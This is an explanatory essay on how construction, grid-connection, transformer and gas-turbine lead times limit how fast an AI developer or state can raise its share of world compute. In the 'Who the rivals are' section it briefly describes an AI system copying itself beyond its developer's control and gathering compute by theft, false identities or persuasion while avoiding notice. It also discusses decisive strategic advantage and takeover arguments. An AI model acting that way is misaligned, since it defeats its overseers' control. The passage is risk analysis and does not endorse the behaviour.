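# Power, data-center and chip-fab lead times as limits on how fast AI rivals can expand compute

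## How could construction delays limit one AI system's lead over its rivals?

Compute is the computing capacity available for training and running AI models. It depends on how many AI chips are in operation and how powerful they are. Analysts measure it in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the peak speed of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. The chips run in data centers, large buildings full of servers. The biggest sites under construction will each draw more than a gigawatt (GW), or a billion watts, about what one large nuclear reactor produces.

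AI systems already help write AI software. Some writers on AI risk worry that if these systems came to do most of that work, one developer's system might improve so fast that within months nobody else could compete with it or restrain it. Construction delays could limit such a lead because adding computing capacity, unlike improving software, requires manufacturing and construction, which are slow.

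### The argument and its premises

Put as an argument, the thought runs like this:

1. Capability depends on compute. A developer that wants a much stronger AI system, or many more copies of the one it has, needs more compute.
2. More compute requires new physical plant: chips and the factories that make them, data centers, and a supply of electricity.
3. New plant takes years.
4. Competitors depend on the same suppliers, and none of them can obtain a much larger part of the new plant than the others.
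5. Therefore no competitor can outgrow the others faster than the industry completes new plant.

Construction delays alone don't stop one competitor from pulling ahead, because it may be able to buy most of what shared suppliers produce. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute and industry can add only 50 a year, whatever anyone offers to pay. A competitor that starts with 10 units and buys all 50 new ones ends the year with 60 of 150. Its share rises from 10% to 40%, even though no factory worked any faster. How far it can pull ahead therefore depends a good deal on whether money, early contracts or a government's favor can win it most of the new supply.

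Few people dispute that compute matters. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes it as "a critical ingredient for AI development, training, and deployment". Lennart Heim, a policy researcher who specialises in compute, explained the demands of deployment in a spring 2026 interview, Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. If ten times as many people use AI ten times as heavily, he said, the provider needs close to a hundred times the compute. People disagree about whether capability could rise a long way without more chips. It might do so through a software intelligence explosion, a hypothesised feedback loop in which AI improves AI software ever faster on existing hardware. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, models this case.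 When AI labor grows without limit and compute stays fixed, the pace of software progress may approach a ceiling. A low ceiling would support the idea that a large lead requires more chips, while a high one would leave room for a large lead on the same machines.

The world as a whole needs new facilities to expand its compute, but a single competitor may not. It might rent chips that someone else has already installed, buy the company that owns them, or, if it is a state, requisition them. It might also seize a rival's capacity or destroy it. Destroying it would improve the attacker's relative position without adding any chips.

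The lead time for expanding compute depends on what is being added, such as a grid connection, a generator, a building or a batch of chips. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated waits ranging from almost none for rented chips to four or five years for a new leading-edge chip factory. Long waits may postpone growth without slowing it, because a buyer who orders every year for delivery three years later still receives something every year once the first order arrives.

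### From wafer to running model

A chip factory, or fab, prints circuits on silicon wafers, which are then cut into logic dies, the processors that do the calculating. In a step called advanced packaging, a packaging plant joins the dies to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that AI processors need to run at full speed. The main version of this step is CoWoS, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. In a study of the chip supply chain, Epoch AI estimates that fabs make the logic dies roughly 16 weeks before a finished chip ships, and that packaging happens roughly 8 weeks before. The memory has to be on hand by the time packaging starts.

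The chips then go to a data center, where technicians install them. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that it took about three months from delivery to earn the first income from the hardware, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. The building needs cooling and power transformers, the large devices that change voltage between the grid and a big user. It also needs either a grid connection or its own on-site generators (behind-the-meter power). Once the electricity is on, the operator can load and run a model.

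The chip steps take about five to seven months in total if every factory involved has room for the order and a powered building is ready. The wait stretches to years when one step has no spare capacity and someone has to build more. According to the supply-chain study, memory and packaging were the scarce steps in 2025, while logic dies were plentiful by comparison. The steps also overlap, since a builder can pour foundations while a fab is still processing wafers. The total wait is therefore close to the longest chain of dependent steps, so a developer whose grid connection will come in three years gains little from chips that arrive in one.

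Suppliers have good reason not to keep spare capacity for sudden surges in demand, since they would still need orders for a new factory long after the surge ended. Heim told Scientific American that TSMC risks bankruptcy if it builds a factory and fails to keep it about 80 percent busy, so it treats a request for a hundred times more chips as crazy. Gas turbine makers, whose industry had been flat for a decade, are similarly wary of expanding.

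### Lead time, throughput and backlog

Lead time is the time from ordering or approving something to its being ready for use, but the start and end points are often vague. For a new fab, Epoch AI counts from when investors can credibly signal that they will pay for it to some point between the first chips, many of them faulty, and production at full capacity. Estimates for the same plant can therefore differ by a year or more, and by even more if only one includes the time needed to get permits.

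Throughput is how much a factory or an industry delivers per year, whatever the wait for any one order. Backlog is the orders a supplier has accepted and not yet delivered. If output is steady and the supplier serves customers in order, a simple relation connects the three, which queueing theorists know as Little's law:

wait for a new order = backlog ÷ yearly throughput

A hypothetical factory that delivers 40 turbines a year and has 120 on order would make a new customer wait three years. If it doubled its output to 80 a year, the wait would fall to a year and a half. If output stayed at 40 while 60 new orders came in each year, the backlog would grow by 20 turbines a year, and the wait for a new customer would grow by six months a year. The wait is the backlog divided by yearly output, regardless of how long workers spend on each turbine. If a turbine takes nine months to build, the other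 27 months of the three-year wait are spent in the queue.

Meanwhile, customers who joined the queue three years ago are receiving 40 turbines a year. A supplier with long lead times can therefore still deliver a lot, and even increase its deliveries rapidly. For example, *Nvidia demand nearly doubles as supply meets only 70%* (Chen, 2026) reported in August that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had risen 106% in a year, to $96 billion, and that the company could still meet only about 70% of customer demand. If all that demand were firm orders, about 30 of every 100 chips ordered would join the backlog. The industry copes by making commitments far in advance. By November, Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers had reached $540 billion, more than four times its revenue for the quarter, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026).

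### What it means to outgrow a rival

The compute stock is all the AI chips installed and running at a given moment. It is smaller than the number sold because installation takes time. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running if the lag between sale and operation was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two.

Compute share is the fraction of the world's compute stock that one competitor can use, which may differ from the fraction it owns. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, mostly rent their compute. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, probably used less than half of that, since Google's cloud customers and other products used the rest. OpenAI's share at the time was around 10% to 15%.

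A company can expand its compute enormously without gaining on its rivals. Suppose one company has 3 million H100e and another has 1 million, and both triple their stock in a year. The gap between them widens from 2 million to 6 million, but their shares stay the same and the smaller company is still exactly one year behind. Here, outgrowing rivals means raising one's share of total compute. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's stock roughly tripled, which implies that its share rose by about a third. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies the same arithmetic to national economies.

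Construction delays make it harder for a leader to pull away, but also harder for its rivals to catch up. If everyone's compute triples each year, a competitor with a third of the leader's compute needs one year to reach the leader's present level. If delays cut everyone's growth to 50% a year, the same competitor needs about 2.7 years. The leader's share of compute is unchanged, but its lead in time has almost tripled.

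### Who the rivals are

"Rival" can mean three different things. The most familiar is a company or state that uses AI. It has bank accounts, lawyers and a credit record, so it can order a turbine and get a place in the manufacturer's queue.

An AI system could also shape its operator's decisions. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, by the AI forecasting writer Daniel Kokotajlo, imagines a corporation that AIs it built or bought have already taken over, and that then gains control of a government through lobbying and activism. The process could be much less dramatic. Managers might come to accept whatever the system recommends about budgets and sites. A human would still sign the turbine order, so the manufacturer would see nothing unusual about it.

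The last is an AI system acting against its operator, for instance one that has copied itself to machines its developer does not control. It cannot order a turbine openly, because a supplier will want a legal customer, a deposit and a site with permits, and each of these invites questions. It would have to use existing capacity, by stealing it, renting it under a false identity, or persuading people to act for it. Construction delays would therefore do little to hold it back in the short run. Its main limit would be how much running capacity it could take and keep without the owners noticing.

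### Decisive advantage and the value of time

A lead matters because of what its holder might do with it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead, in technology and other respects, that is "sufficient to enable [its holder] to achieve complete world domination". A company or state with that ability might still be too cautious or too decent to use it. No particular share of compute corresponds to a decisive strategic advantage, though a share that rises quickly toward the whole would be one way to gain one.

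*Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014) summarizes Bostrom's argument that the leading project in past technological races was typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If an AI system goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a few weeks, a project with a three-month lead will finish that transition before the next project begins it. But if the transition has to wait for several years of construction, followers will begin it while the leader is still building. Bostrom thought these followers may still be far behind when the lead matters. In a dissent on the same page, AI researcher Paul Christiano thought a small group was unlikely to gain a decisive lead in any case. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world.

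Gradual AI progress does not by itself rule out a decisive strategic advantage. Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a modest lead might be enough, and later estimated the lead needed at 0.3 to 3 years. Kokotajlo then withdrew the post's main argument in a review of it. A lead measured in time automatically shrinks as general progress speeds up, unless the leader produces much of that progress.

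If expanding compute took years, legislators, regulators, other governments and competing firms would have time to notice and act. Power plants and gigawatt data centers are hard to hide, and permit applications and equipment orders reveal them well before they run. Laws, treaties and rival investments also take years. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that fast AI progress would force decisions much faster than human institutions are designed to make them, with no time for slow trial and error. Construction delays would relieve that pressure to the extent that a competitor has to build. A competitor can instead rent existing chips, which moves compute from one user to another without construction, and outsiders may learn of the contract only afterwards.

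## How long does a data center wait for a grid connection?

A competitor that builds its own data center needs electricity at the site, and getting it can take longer than any other part of the project. Developers in some US regions wait up to seven years to bring a data center online, according to *Large Load Reform*, a July 2026 analysis by Majkut, Garcia and Gilchrist for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). That time includes applications, engineering studies, manufacturing and construction. Regulators can shorten the studies but have much less influence over how fast factories make transformers.

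### Two queues

Anyone who wants to connect something large to the grid must apply first, so that engineers can check what the connection would do. Supply and demand must match at every moment, and a line that carries too much power heats up, sags and eventually fails. Power plants apply to feed electricity in, while large loads (single big users such as data centers) apply to draw it out. Grid operators and utilities have mostly handled the two kinds of request separately, so there are two interconnection queues, or lists of projects waiting for study and approval.

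The power plant queue is the older one. In 2003 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates power transmission between US states, set a standard procedure for plants above 20 megawatts (MW, a million watts each). Engineers studied projects one at a time, in order of arrival. *Fast and Secure Grid Interconnection for American AI Leadership* (2026), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, explains why this led to a backlog. Developers could learn the cost of a connection only from a study, so many filed requests for sites they might never use, hoping to find a cheap one. By the early 2020s the queue held over 2,000 gigawatts (GW), more than the capacity of all existing US power plants.

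The median power plant waited less than 20 months for a grid connection in 2005 and 55 months by 2023 (Gillett, 2026, *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*). For plants that came online in 2025, the median time from request to commercial operation was five years, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (cited in Osmonbekov, 2026, *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*). The five years include the time developers took to finance and build their plants, so grid operators account for only part of it.

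FERC changed the procedure in 2023. Engineers now study proposed plants in yearly groups, developers pay deposits and withdrawal penalties, and utilities pay penalties if they miss their deadlines. The queue then shrank from about 2,600 GW in 2023 to about 2,300 GW in 2024, its first decline in decades.

There is no national procedure for connecting large loads to the grid, and each utility follows its own. PJM Interconnection runs the grid across 13 states, and its territory includes northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers. PJM has no queue for loads. Its utilities tell it how much new demand they expect, and PJM adds that demand to its forecast, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026).

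A data center depends on the queue for new power plants as well as its own, because its connection may be ready while the region still lacks the plants to feed it. PJM has forecast that its peak demand will grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, 30 GW of it from data centers. PJM's independent market monitor wanted new large loads to wait in a queue until there were enough plants and lines to serve them. According to RTO Insider, PJM's board preferred to let them connect if they brought their own capacity or accepted cuts to their power, and FERC denied a complaint from the monitor on the subject.

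### From application to power

A developer applies to the local utility, stating how much power the data center needs, where and from when. In most cases the utility then asks the regional grid operator for transmission service on the data center's behalf. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in the central United States, charges a $10,000 fee and takes a $100,000 study deposit, plus another $200,000 if the load needs a detailed simulation of fast electrical disturbances. FERC judged that these deposits would discourage speculative requests, but they are tiny next to the cost of a large AI campus. Gillett puts the cost of the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, a project led by OpenAI and SoftBank, at well over $40 billion.

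Engineers next study the data center's effect on the grid by adding it to a computer model and simulating stressful conditions, such as the hottest day of the year. If a line or substation would overload, they list the upgrades that would prevent it. PJM now expects its studies to take about two years, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026). FERC would like grid operators to finish a large load's study within 60 to 90 days.

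Studies take so long partly because projects affect one another. Suppose a substation has room for 500 MW and two data centers apply, each for 300 MW. The first fits, but the second needs an additional transformer, and in many places it has to pay the whole cost, even if other customers also benefit. If the first drops out, the second no longer needs the transformer, and engineers may have to redo its study and those of everyone behind it.

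Grid upgrades are expensive enough to cause disputes over who pays for them. Buckeye, a power cooperative, told FERC that load growth of about 10 GW in one part of PJM, driven largely by data centers, had led to about $12 billion of transmission investment. Researchers at Cornell University estimated that data center growth led to $8.25 billion of infrastructure costs in four US grids in 2025, of which data centers covered $3.12 billion, or 38% (Arshad, 2026, *A ‘mismatch in timing’*). Other customers pay the rest. Utilities now ask data center developers for more money in advance, in case a project never opens and leaves them with a useless substation.

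Once the parties agree on costs, the utility builds or enlarges a substation and, if necessary, runs new lines to it. A large transmission project can take a decade. Local rules often prevent the data center's owner from doing this work itself, even when the utility's crews have a backlog of several years.

The utility then energises the site, meaning it switches on the supply. Grid operators increasingly attach conditions to this step. SPP requires live data on consumption, equipment that lets the transmission operator disconnect the load remotely, and a limit of 20 MW a minute on how fast consumption can rise or fall. At that rate a 1 GW data center would need 50 minutes to go from zero to full power. Operators have reason to be cautious, because in July 2024 a fault on the transmission network led data centers drawing about 1,500 MW to drop off the grid at once, and the supply frequency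 spiked dangerously.

### Current waits

Published figures cover different stretches of this process, so the table shows what each one measures.

| Where | What the figure covers | Wait | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some US regions | Bringing a data center or other large load online | Up to 7 years | Majkut and colleagues, July 2026 |
| One utility's area in PJM | Full operation of a 500 MW data center with a conventional connection | About 5 to 7 years | Camus Energy, cited by IFP, March 2026 |
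| PJM | The operator's studies alone | About 2 years, or 1 year under a proposed reform | PJM Inside Lines, November 2026 |
| United States | Power plants, from request to operation | Median of 5 years for plants opened in 2025 | Osmonbekov, September 2026 |

The CSIS analysts do not name the regions where developers wait seven years, and their figure is a maximum. The Camus range is more specific, but it comes from only six sites and combines two of the company's estimates, about two years for a flexible connection and a further three to five for a conventional one. Still, both sources indicate that waits of several years are common where developers most want to build data centers. Developers typically hope for power within one to two years. Kathryn Burke, who works on energy at the insurance firm Marsh, told Osmonbekov that she expected 50% to 60% of data center projects to miss that target.

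The problem is more urgent in some regions than in others. Data center capacity has grown fastest in the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO) region, at 43% a year since 2020, according to *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (Wilson and Li, 2026). New England has received few data center proposals, so its grid operator has had less reason to hurry. In California, the companies that own the transmission lines run the load studies, each under its own rules.

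China is adding power plants much faster than the United States. Its National Energy Administration put the country's generating capacity at about 3,350 GW at the end of 2024, 14.6% more than a year earlier. The insurance broker Howden estimates that US grid capacity has grown by about 2% a year since 2000. These figures somewhat overstate China's lead, since much of its new capacity is solar and wind, which produce less energy per gigawatt than gas or nuclear plants. Faster capacity growth also doesn't guarantee a faster connection, because a Chinese data center needs a substation too. But a utility with plenty of new supply has less reason to make a large customer wait. IFP fears that slow connections could cause the United States to lose its lead in AI to countries with more coordinated industrial policies.

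### Why queue totals overstate demand

News reports have put requests to connect large loads to the Texas grid at 226 GW. Epoch AI and an energy research institute projected that AI would use about 100 GW worldwide in 2030 if growth continued at its 2025 rate. Not every Texas request is for AI, but developers clearly will not build most of what they have requested.

Data center developers request more power than they need for the same reason that power plant developers applied for too many connections. Nobody knows the cost or date of a connection until the utility has studied it, so a company that wants one 1 GW site may apply in five places and plan to keep the best. Its requests then add up to 5 GW, and if they go to different utilities, each utility may not know about the other requests. The power plant queue shrank after FERC raised deposits, which suggests that much of it was also speculative.

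Inflated request totals make the wait look longer than it is. By the formula in the previous section, a utility with 50 GW of requests that can connect 5 GW a year has a ten-year wait. If four-fifths of those requests will disappear, the real backlog is 10 GW and the wait is two years. Speculative requests still cause some delay, because engineers spend time studying them and then repeat other studies when they are withdrawn.

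Grid operators have started to filter the requests. In 2026 PJM told utilities to ask their large customers whether they had applied elsewhere for the same project. It also began to require a firm commitment, such as a construction contract, for near-term demand. But forecasts remain unstable. In a single year, ComEd, the utility that serves Chicago, raised its forecast of growth in large-load demand by 2040 from 5 GW to 11 GW.

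### Transformers

Even an approved project needs power transformers, because the grid carries electricity over long distances at high voltage. For a given amount of power, raising the voltage tenfold cuts the current tenfold and the heat lost in the line a hundredfold, because the loss is proportional to the square of the current. Power plants therefore use generator step-up transformers to raise the voltage, and a substation transformer near the data center lowers it again.

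Manufacturers build large transformers to order, for a particular voltage, site and set of utility standards. The core needs grain-oriented electrical steel, which US producers make in limited amounts, and the windings need a lot of copper. The business has historically earned low margins, and after years of weak investment it had little spare capacity when demand rose. POWER Magazine's *Transformers in 2026* cites a survey by the consulting firm Wood Mackenzie, which found that lead times in the second quarter of 2025 averaged 128 weeks, or about two and a half years, for power transformers and 144 weeks for the step-up units that serve power plants. Demand for step-up units had grown 274% since 2019.

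In May 2026, pv magazine reported that PwC, another consulting firm, estimated waits of up to four years for high-capacity units. *Data center surge is driving up transformer costs* (Behr, 2025) reported that Wood Mackenzie had already given four years as the maximum in August 2025. The longest waits have therefore probably not changed much, but two maximums from different firms are weak evidence about the average.

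Patrick Tarver, a transformer broker, told POWER Magazine that there was no shortage. He said he could deliver a standard substation transformer within 12 to 14 months of the buyer approving the engineering drawings, and blamed the delays on utilities that buy only from familiar manufacturers. Tarver has an interest in saying so, and his estimate excludes the time spent on design. Utilities also have legitimate reasons to be selective, such as testing, cybersecurity and domestic-content requirements. But if he is even partly right, a buyer willing to qualify new suppliers could get equipment much sooner than the survey average.

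Trade policy limits US buyers' choice of transformers. Imports were on course to supply 80% of large high-voltage transformers in the United States in 2025. Tariffs have raised their cost, and restrictions on Chinese content discourage projects that rely on federal incentives from buying Chinese equipment. New US factories should help once they open. Siemens Energy plans to begin production in North Carolina in early 2027, and Hitachi Energy's plant in Virginia, which will be the country's largest for large transformers, is due by 2028.

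The order of a developer's steps matters as much as their length. Suppose the study takes two years and the transformer 128 weeks. If the developer waits for the study before ordering, the transformer arrives after about four and a half years. Cutting the study to 90 days reduces this to about 2.7 years. Ordering on the day of the application reduces it to about two and a half years, even if the study takes two years, but the transformer might not suit the site. Some companies already take a similar risk by paying a premium for factory slots before they have chosen a location. A rich company can afford to take several such risks, while a smaller rival may have to wait for the study.

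### What federal regulators have changed

In October 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, directed FERC to consider a national rule for connecting loads above 20 MW. On June 18, 2026, FERC instead sent separate orders to the six regional grid operators it regulates, though many people had expected a national rule. These six operators, which do not include the Texas operator, serve nearly two-thirds of US electricity demand. Wilson and Li, lawyers at Willkie Farr & Gallagher, think FERC chose separate orders partly because they would stand up better to challenges from states. Sorg and Paullin (2026) reported in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that the orders stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted.

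FERC gave each operator 60 days to defend its existing rules or propose better ones, and 30 days to explain how it would secure enough generation. FERC's order to PJM, *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), suggests defining a large load as a new customer of at least 50 MW connected at more than 69,000 volts. FERC asked operators for faster studies and for new services for customers willing to cut their consumption. It also asked them to study data centers together with nearby power plants and to set clear terms for sites that contain both. A utility serving a data center would have to guarantee a minimum payment towards the upgrades, so that other customers don't pay for them if the data center never connects.

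CSIS analysts compared the six grid operators' existing rules with FERC's five areas of reform and judged the rules plausibly good enough in only six of the 30 cases. SPP came closest. The analysts expected changes to arrive piecemeal over several years.

States keep considerable power over the outcome. They set retail prices, divide costs among retail customers, and decide which companies may serve those customers and where developers can put power plants and data centers. Local voters can also stop projects, and a faster federal study doesn't help a project that cannot get a site. In November 2026, voters rejected data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Arshad.

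The limits of FERC's authority also affected its response to PJM, which had proposed to cut power to large loads that did not bring matching new generation. FERC rejected most of that plan on October 9 because it intruded on state powers and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). On November 16, PJM filed a different proposal that would study power plants and large loads together and cut the time from two years to one. It asked for a decision within 120 days, by mid-March 2027.

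Even if the plan works, a year is about four times the upper end of FERC's target. John Miller of the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, which represents large electricity buyers, predicted in an opinion article, *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* (2026), that the plan's combined process would slow both new generation and customer connections.

Five regional operators had filed reforms by November 19 (Patel, 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). MISO also plans to study a large load and its associated power plant at the same time instead of one after the other. In November FERC approved a separate MISO plan to speed up older studies covering about 125 GW of generation and storage (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves MISO plan to speed legacy interconnection study process*). None of this will shorten waits much before 2027. FERC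 also told operators not to disrupt connection agreements that customers had already signed or nearly finished negotiating, so companies that secured power early will keep that advantage.

### Flexible connection

Utilities size the grid for its busiest hours, which may total only a few a year, so part of it stands idle the rest of the time. They usually assume that a new data center will draw full power during those hours, and they build enough equipment to supply it, which is known as firm service. With a flexible connection, the data center agrees to reduce its consumption or switch to its own supply when the grid is under strain. In return, it can connect before the utility has finished all the upgrades.

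Researchers at Duke University's Nicholas Institute estimated that the US grid could take on 76 GW of new load with minimal expansion if the new users accepted cuts averaging 0.25% a year, or less than 22 hours. That is about two and a half times the growth in data center demand that PJM forecast for 2024 to 2030, but a national total does not show whether a particular substation has room. The Camus study of individual sites found that a 500 MW data center could reach full operation in about two years if it accepted a flexible connection and arranged its own generating capacity. Grid power was available for more than 99% of hours, and the data center needed on-site energy for 40 to 70 hours a year.

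This is a very good trade for an AI developer. Shutting a site down completely for 70 hours would lose 0.8% of a year's computing, while waiting three more years for firm service would lose three years of it.

*Understanding FERC's Large Load Orders*, by the clean-energy nonprofit RMI, describes three services that FERC wants grid operators to offer. Interim service is interruptible and becomes firm once the utility completes grid upgrades. Non-firm contract demand is permanent, but the operator cuts it before firm service. With firm contract demand, the data center reserves firm service for part of its load and covers the rest with its own generation or non-firm service.

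Few developers can choose such a connection yet. FERC approved SPP's version in June 2026, with a maximum term of seven years to encourage customers to arrange firm supply. The CSIS analysts found that only a handful of operators had made real use of such arrangements. Data centers that cannot pause their work also need their own supply for the hours when the grid cuts them off. Some developers plan to generate most or all of their electricity on site, so they must wait for turbine and generator makers instead of the grid operator.

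## How quickly can new power plants or on-site generators be supplied?

Most developers who generate their own electricity burn natural gas in turbines or engines. A gas turbine burns gas in compressed air and uses the hot exhaust to spin blades that turn a generator. The largest models, called heavy-duty or frame turbines, produce roughly 400 MW each. A combined-cycle plant also uses the exhaust to boil water for a steam turbine, to get more electricity from the same gas. Utilities buy these turbines too, so an AI developer that bypasses the grid still competes with utilities for equipment.

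### Why large turbines are scarce

GE Vernova of the United States, Siemens Energy of Germany and Mitsubishi Power of Japan dominate the gas turbine market. Mark Nelson, an energy consultant, told Fortune that only a few companies could make the most efficient models. The blades just behind the combustion chamber are especially hard to make, because the gas around them is hotter than the melting point of their metal. Foundries cast them from nickel alloys, often as single crystals, with internal channels for cooling air. The rotor needs very large steel forgings, which few forges can make. Turbine makers test new suppliers of either part at length before relying on them, and the blade foundries also supply jet engine makers. A turbine maker with spare assembly space may therefore still be unable to raise output.

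Demand for gas turbines has meanwhile risen to over 100 GW a year, from an average of 30 GW in the decade before the pandemic, according to Javier Cavada, who heads Mitsubishi Power in Europe, the Middle East and Africa (S&P Global, *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand*, 2026). He blamed the shortage on the capacity of the whole supply chain. Turbines would be scarce even if the AI boom ended, because data centers explain only part of the increase. Siemens Energy expects a market of 110 to 120 GW a year, of which 70 to 80 GW would exist without data centers, largely because countries are replacing coal with gas (S&P Global, *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand*, 2026).

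Gas turbine makers are expanding cautiously after years of overcapacity, which Turbomachinery Magazine (2026) described in August. GE Vernova is installing about 400 new machines in its existing plants by the end of 2026. It plans to raise output from 20 GW a year in late 2026 to 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030, according to Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026).

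### Backlogs and delivery dates

A customer can place a firm order or reserve a slot in the factory's schedule before signing one. Siemens Energy expects reservations to become orders within six to 12 months on average. Only some published backlogs include reservations. The table combines company figures from the articles above with reports by EUCI, an energy training company, and the trade publication Utility Dive.

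| Maker | Backlog | Yearly output | Quoted delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 116 GW in July 2026: 53 GW of firm orders and 63 GW of reservations | 20 GW from late 2026, 30 GW by 2030 | Taking reservations for 2031 |
| Siemens Energy | About 60 GW of orders in spring 2026; 90 to 100 GW with reservations expected by the end of September | About 35 large and 80 medium turbines; plans for 50 and 100 by 2028 | About three years; 2029 and 2030 slots filling quickly |
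| Mitsubishi Power | 32 GW of orders in August 2026 | Plans to double capacity | Five years or more; signing contracts for 2031 to 2034 |

By the formula from the first section, GE Vernova's 116 GW backlog would take 5.8 years to clear at 20 GW a year and 4.8 years at 24 GW. A customer joining the end of the queue in July 2026 would receive a turbine between spring 2031 and spring 2032. Because output should rise, a year-by-year count gives a better estimate. If the company ships 10 GW in the second half of 2026, 20 GW in 2027, 24 GW in 2028, 27 GW in 2029 and 30 GW in 2030, it will have shipped 111 GW by the end of 2030, and the last of the 116 GW would ship early in 2031. This is consistent with Martucci (2026), *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, which reported that the company was taking reservations for 2031.

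On the same schedule, GE Vernova could deliver its 53 GW of firm orders by the end of 2028, about two and a half years after July 2026. The company's backlog can therefore justify a quoted wait of about three years if only firm orders are counted, or a delivery date of 2031 if reservations are included. The later date applies to a new buyer unless a customer ahead of it gives up a slot.

Siemens Energy's statements vary in a similar way. If its large turbines average 400 MW and its medium ones 50 MW, which is a guess at the mix, it can make about 18 GW a year. Its 60 GW of orders would then take 3.3 years to fill. Orders and reservations together come to around 95 GW, which would take more than five years at present output and nearly four at the planned rate. This would fit both the three-year wait and the chief financial officer's statement, in Bloomberg's *Siemens Energy Sees Data Centers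 Driving Demand Into 2030s* (2026), that major parts of the business had sold out until 2030 and beyond. Mitsubishi's dates may partly reflect when its customers want their plants, since Cavada said that Gulf governments were contracting now for plants they want after 2030.

Delivery times also depend on turbine size. Baker Hughes, which makes smaller turbines, took an order for ten 28.3 MW units for data centers in Georgia and Texas, with the first deliveries due in 2027, according to JPT's *Gas Turbine Order Furthers Baker Hughes' Attention on Data Centers*.

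The estimate for GE Vernova depends on a factory expansion that had barely increased deliveries by mid-2026. The company shipped 3 GW in the second quarter, and at that rate of 12 GW a year the backlog would last almost ten years. The backlog also grew by 16 GW that quarter, so the company must have signed about 19 GW of new business, nearly a full year's output at the higher rate expected from the expansion. GE Vernova had reported a combined total of 62 GW three quarters earlier. In November the company expected at least 130 GW by the end of 2026, according to *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site ServerNews. It also expected its average price per kilowatt for the year to be almost 50% above 2025.

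Some of these orders are speculative, as in the grid queues. Buyers have paid deposits on turbines without having a site for them, and there is now a resale market for their delivery slots. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026), a report from the chip and data-center research firm SemiAnalysis, describes one slot that sold for 16% above the factory price, or 46% once all costs were included. A company that buys a resold slot receives a turbine within about two years instead of five. Resale doesn't increase the number of turbines, but it lets a rich company move ahead of others in the queue.

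### From turbine to power plant

A delivered turbine still needs a building, a gas supply and a step-up transformer. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) puts the lead times for turbines and step-up transformers at three to four years each, up from about 18 months. It estimates that a new gas plant now takes at least four years to develop, up from about two, and that combined-cycle plants take four to six. By that estimate, a gas plant that a utility starts planning in late 2026 would not produce electricity before the end of 2030.

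The same SemiAnalysis team forecasts that the United States will add less than 10 GW of gas plants a year in 2026 and 2027, and over 20 GW a year each of solar panels and batteries. Planners count only a small part of the solar and battery capacity, because solar output falls in the evening and most batteries run for only a few hours. This leaves about 15 GW a year of new supply that planners can rely on. The team expects yearly US data-center additions to rise from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW in 2030. Even if actual additions are half the forecast, new plants on the grid could not serve all of them.

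### Faster ways to generate power

A developer that needs power quickly can install many small generators on its own site. In June 2026, developers of most such projects in the United States wanted power in 2027 or 2028, far sooner than a new combined-cycle plant could provide it. The main options have different drawbacks.

| Technology | When a new project could have power | Cost and drawbacks |
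|---|---|---|
| Small gas turbines | 2027 for some orders, but after 2030 for new slots at leading makers | Use more gas than a combined-cycle plant; air permits |
| Gas engines | Mostly 2027 or 2028 | Hundreds of units to maintain; air permits |
| Fuel cells | Mostly 2027 or 2028 | Unproven at gigawatt scale; need extra equipment to handle sudden changes in load |
| Solar with batteries | Small sites already run | Free fuel and easy air permits, but a gigawatt needs vast amounts of land and storage |
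| Restarted nuclear plants | Three to four years after the decision | About $2 billion per GW in one case; few suitable reactors |
| New nuclear plants | Early 2030s for the first small reactors | Over $30 billion for the latest pair of large US reactors |

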